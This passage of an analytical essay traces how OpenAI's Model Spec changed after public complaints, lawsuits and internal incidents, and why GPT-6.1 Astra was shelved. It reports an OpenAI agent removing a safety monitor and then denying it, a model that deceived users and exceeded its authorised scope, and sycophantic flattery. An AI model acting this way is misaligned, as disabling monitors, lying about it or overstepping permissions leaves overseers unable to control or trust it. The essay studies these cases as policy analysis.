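Even a small reward for pleasing users can determine which answer a model learns to give when its written rules allow several. Suppose the total reward is compliance + *w* × liking. If several answers comply equally well, their rewards differ only in how much users like them, so training favours the best-liked answer whether *w* is 1 or 0.01. In practice, other signals and random variation would interfere. But a company that considers user approval harmless because its weight is tiny may still let it decide most of the cases its rules leave open.

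Even where there is a rule, people may need to explain how it applies. Guo and Wolfe gave the model that graded their tests the whole Model Spec. They found that it graded more accurately when they also added a short note to each conversation explaining what would count as compliance, which is a note that a model in an ordinary chat doesn't get.

OpenAI removed most style rules in October 2026, which left more cases open. It also cut or shortened sections asking the model to love humanity and be curious. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity isn't a matter of style, but mainly criticizes the new examples because many have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Kembery and colleagues found hardly any independent advice on how to write a specification, and they list eight open problems.

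### What complaints have added

OpenAI says it usually revises the Spec in response to public feedback, problems found internally, changes in its policies, and new capabilities or products. It says many changes since the first version came from public feedback, including feedback forms and published criticism, but it rarely identifies which changes did.

| Version | Main changes | Reason OpenAI gave |
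|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | More freedom to discuss controversial subjects | Some changes drew on trials with about 1,000 people |
| 12 September 2025 | Rules for agents, new authority levels | New products and research; public input for some wording |
| 27 October 2025 | Delusions, mania and emotional reliance | To support users' well-being |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users under 18 | To set out how it builds products for teenagers |
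| 18 August 2026 | Teenagers' relationships with the model, false premises | To make the principles clearer |
| 29 October 2026 | Five values, fewer style rules | More capable models need judgement |

The first of these was the largest expansion. The document grew from about 10 pages to 63, according to techyes' *OpenAI is rethinking how AI models handle controversial topics*. OpenAI introduced the principle of "intellectual freedom", that people should be able to explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions. OpenAI says that early results from its trials "directly informed some modifications", but cautions that the trials did not yet reflect broad perspectives. This attribution to feedback is vague. The September 2025 clarification about political content is easier to trace because OpenAI published the panel's responses that led to it.

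Demand for adult content has had less visible effect. OpenAI's panel supported erotica for consenting adults, but the company postponed its decision. The change notes it has published since then list no new rule on erotica for adults.

The rule against flattery is older than the complaints of April 2025, but OpenAI has since added related guidance. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The October version lets people ask for a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because they seem to want to hear it. Both changes could be responses to the complaints about sycophancy, though OpenAI didn't attribute either to complaints.

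The provisions on distress have the clearest chronology. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in late August 2025. On 3 October, OpenAI announced that it had trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise signs of distress better, with guidance from mental health experts. It updated the Spec 24 days later, extending the section on self-harm to delusions and mania and adding the section on emotional reliance. The updated Spec therefore described a policy that was already in use.

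OpenAI didn't mention the lawsuit or the press reports about delusional users in its note on the October 2025 version. But the new text closely matches those cases, and pressure from them probably had some influence. The text matches users' own demands much less closely. OpenAI made the section on emotional reliance a root rule, so users who want a chatbot to encourage dependence can't switch it off. At the time, campaigners for GPT-4o were posting in large numbers, and many of them valued their closeness to the model. If outside pressure shaped this rule, it came mainly from families, journalists and clinicians.

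OpenAI's principles for teenagers followed the letter from 44 attorneys general and the first family lawsuits. They require the model to refuse sexualised role-play and any effort to conceal harm. OpenAI presented them as a clearer statement of how it already built products for young people. That could be true and the pressure could still have mattered, since OpenAI may have built those products that way partly because of it.

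### Changes in manner under the same Spec

OpenAI's release notes list no update to the Model Spec between 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026. In those eight months they record five changes to the manner of ChatGPT's Instant models, which handle everyday conversation:

- 22 January: more conversational
- 10 February: more "measured and grounded"
- 3 March: fewer caveats and dead ends
- 16 March: fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…"
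- 28 May: fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers

Smaller edits to the Spec may have gone unannounced, and the notes aren't a complete history, since they omit the February 2025 version. But none of the five changes required new wording in the Spec. Tone and length were guidelines, and a chatty model and a measured one could both comply. The Spec set limits on a model's manner, and OpenAI adjusted its models within those limits. OpenAI explicitly credited user feedback only for the 3 March change.

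The change of 16 March is harder to classify as style. A teaser at the end of an answer encourages another message whether or not the user needs one. Six months earlier, OpenAI had added a section called "No other objectives", committing itself to optimising answers for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time in the app that doesn't benefit them. The teasers fit badly with that commitment. OpenAI didn't explain how the model came to produce them, though a reward for continuing the conversation would encourage them.

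On 29 October 2026, the same day as the new Spec, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to be more concise and less flattering for people without an account and those on the free and Go plans, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. On the more expensive Plus and Pro plans, OpenAI changed only the model that takes over when users reach their message limit. The main model on those plans may already have flattered people less, but OpenAI didn't say, so it's unclear from the notes whether the two groups were getting different amounts of flattery under the same written rule.

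Release notes are the main place where OpenAI discloses such changes, and they are often too vague to check. Nobody outside the company can test whether a model has become more "grounded", for example. The notes also depend on what the company has noticed. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI accidentally shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time for users who had chosen the Extended setting. It restored the setting on 4 February and then disclosed the error, so any users who complained in the meantime had no official notice to point to.

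### Revisions that nobody outside seems to have asked for

Many of the rules OpenAI has added concern agents, which are models that use software to carry out tasks. In September 2025, after releasing ChatGPT Agent, the company added a rule that a model should act only within a scope the user has agreed to. Another rule was that agents should prefer reversible actions and disclose side effects. OpenAI cited the new product and related research as its reasons.

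Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 version adds a section requiring GPT to support human efforts to oversee it, correct it and shut it down, and to flag evidence that oversight has been compromised. GPT also may not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden task. A new root rule requires GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise.

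Few ChatGPT users would see a model evade oversight, so ratings and support tickets could hardly have produced these rules. Problems inside the company are a more likely source. Constantin notes that OpenAI reported, a week before the update, that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A week is too short for public reaction to have caused such a large rewrite, but OpenAI would have known about the incident before reporting it.

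OpenAI also loosened a rule without any visible demand. It moved the guidance on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, so users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but cites an assessment by Anthropic's Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

### Deciding which complaints count

The best argument for the influence of specifications is that a company needs a standard to decide whether a complaint describes a fault. OpenAI says a public target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". In one of its examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, and the rules require the model to provide the plan without first raising ethical questions. OpenAI will therefore treat a complaint that ChatGPT lectured someone about tobacco as a bug report, but not a complaint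 that it helped a tobacco company.

Since February 2025, OpenAI has intended one section of the Spec to cover every reason its models should have for refusing a request. A complaint about a refusal points to a fault if the refusal has no basis in that section, but not if the model refused to help with a bomb, however many people complain.

OpenAI has also kept some limits that people wanted changed. Its panel supported political messages tailored to individuals, but OpenAI kept its rule against them. The October 2026 rewrite left the red lines unchanged, including a ban on using OpenAI's models for mass surveillance. Ratings would probably never have produced such a ban, because the people under surveillance aren't the ones using the model.

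But OpenAI both writes and applies the standard. When a model's behaviour contradicts the Spec, the company may correct either one. Chan raises the possibility that a developer could respond to public input by rewriting its specification without changing the model. In both cases the complaint appears settled, and only evidence of how the model behaves can show whether its behaviour changed.

Public pressure also affects how OpenAI writes the Spec. In the October 2025 version, the goal of keeping OpenAI's licence to operate includes protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm". Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and teams including legal and communications give input. A complaint that threatens a lawsuit or a scandal can therefore influence the Spec in a way that a thumbs-down can't.

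### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped a release under its internal standards, before any customer could complain. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

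Both faults break rules in the Model Spec, which forbids lying and, from September 2025, requires models to stay within an agreed scope. That doesn't prove that the Spec led OpenAI to stop the release. OpenAI may have drawn its tests from other safety policies, and the press reports don't include the pass mark or the model's scores. In April 2025, OpenAI released a model despite its experts' doubts, but this time a failure to meet standards of behaviour was enough to stop the release.

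Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was also easier in one respect than holding back the flattering GPT-4o would have been. GPT-4o had done well with the people who tried it, so holding it back would have meant overruling them. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its permissions is both less safe and a worse product, so business customers would have had their own reasons to reject it. OpenAI did give up a planned launch in a competitive market, but not for long. Releasebot's copy of the release notes has no entry for GPT-6.1 Astra and lists its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after news of the shelving.
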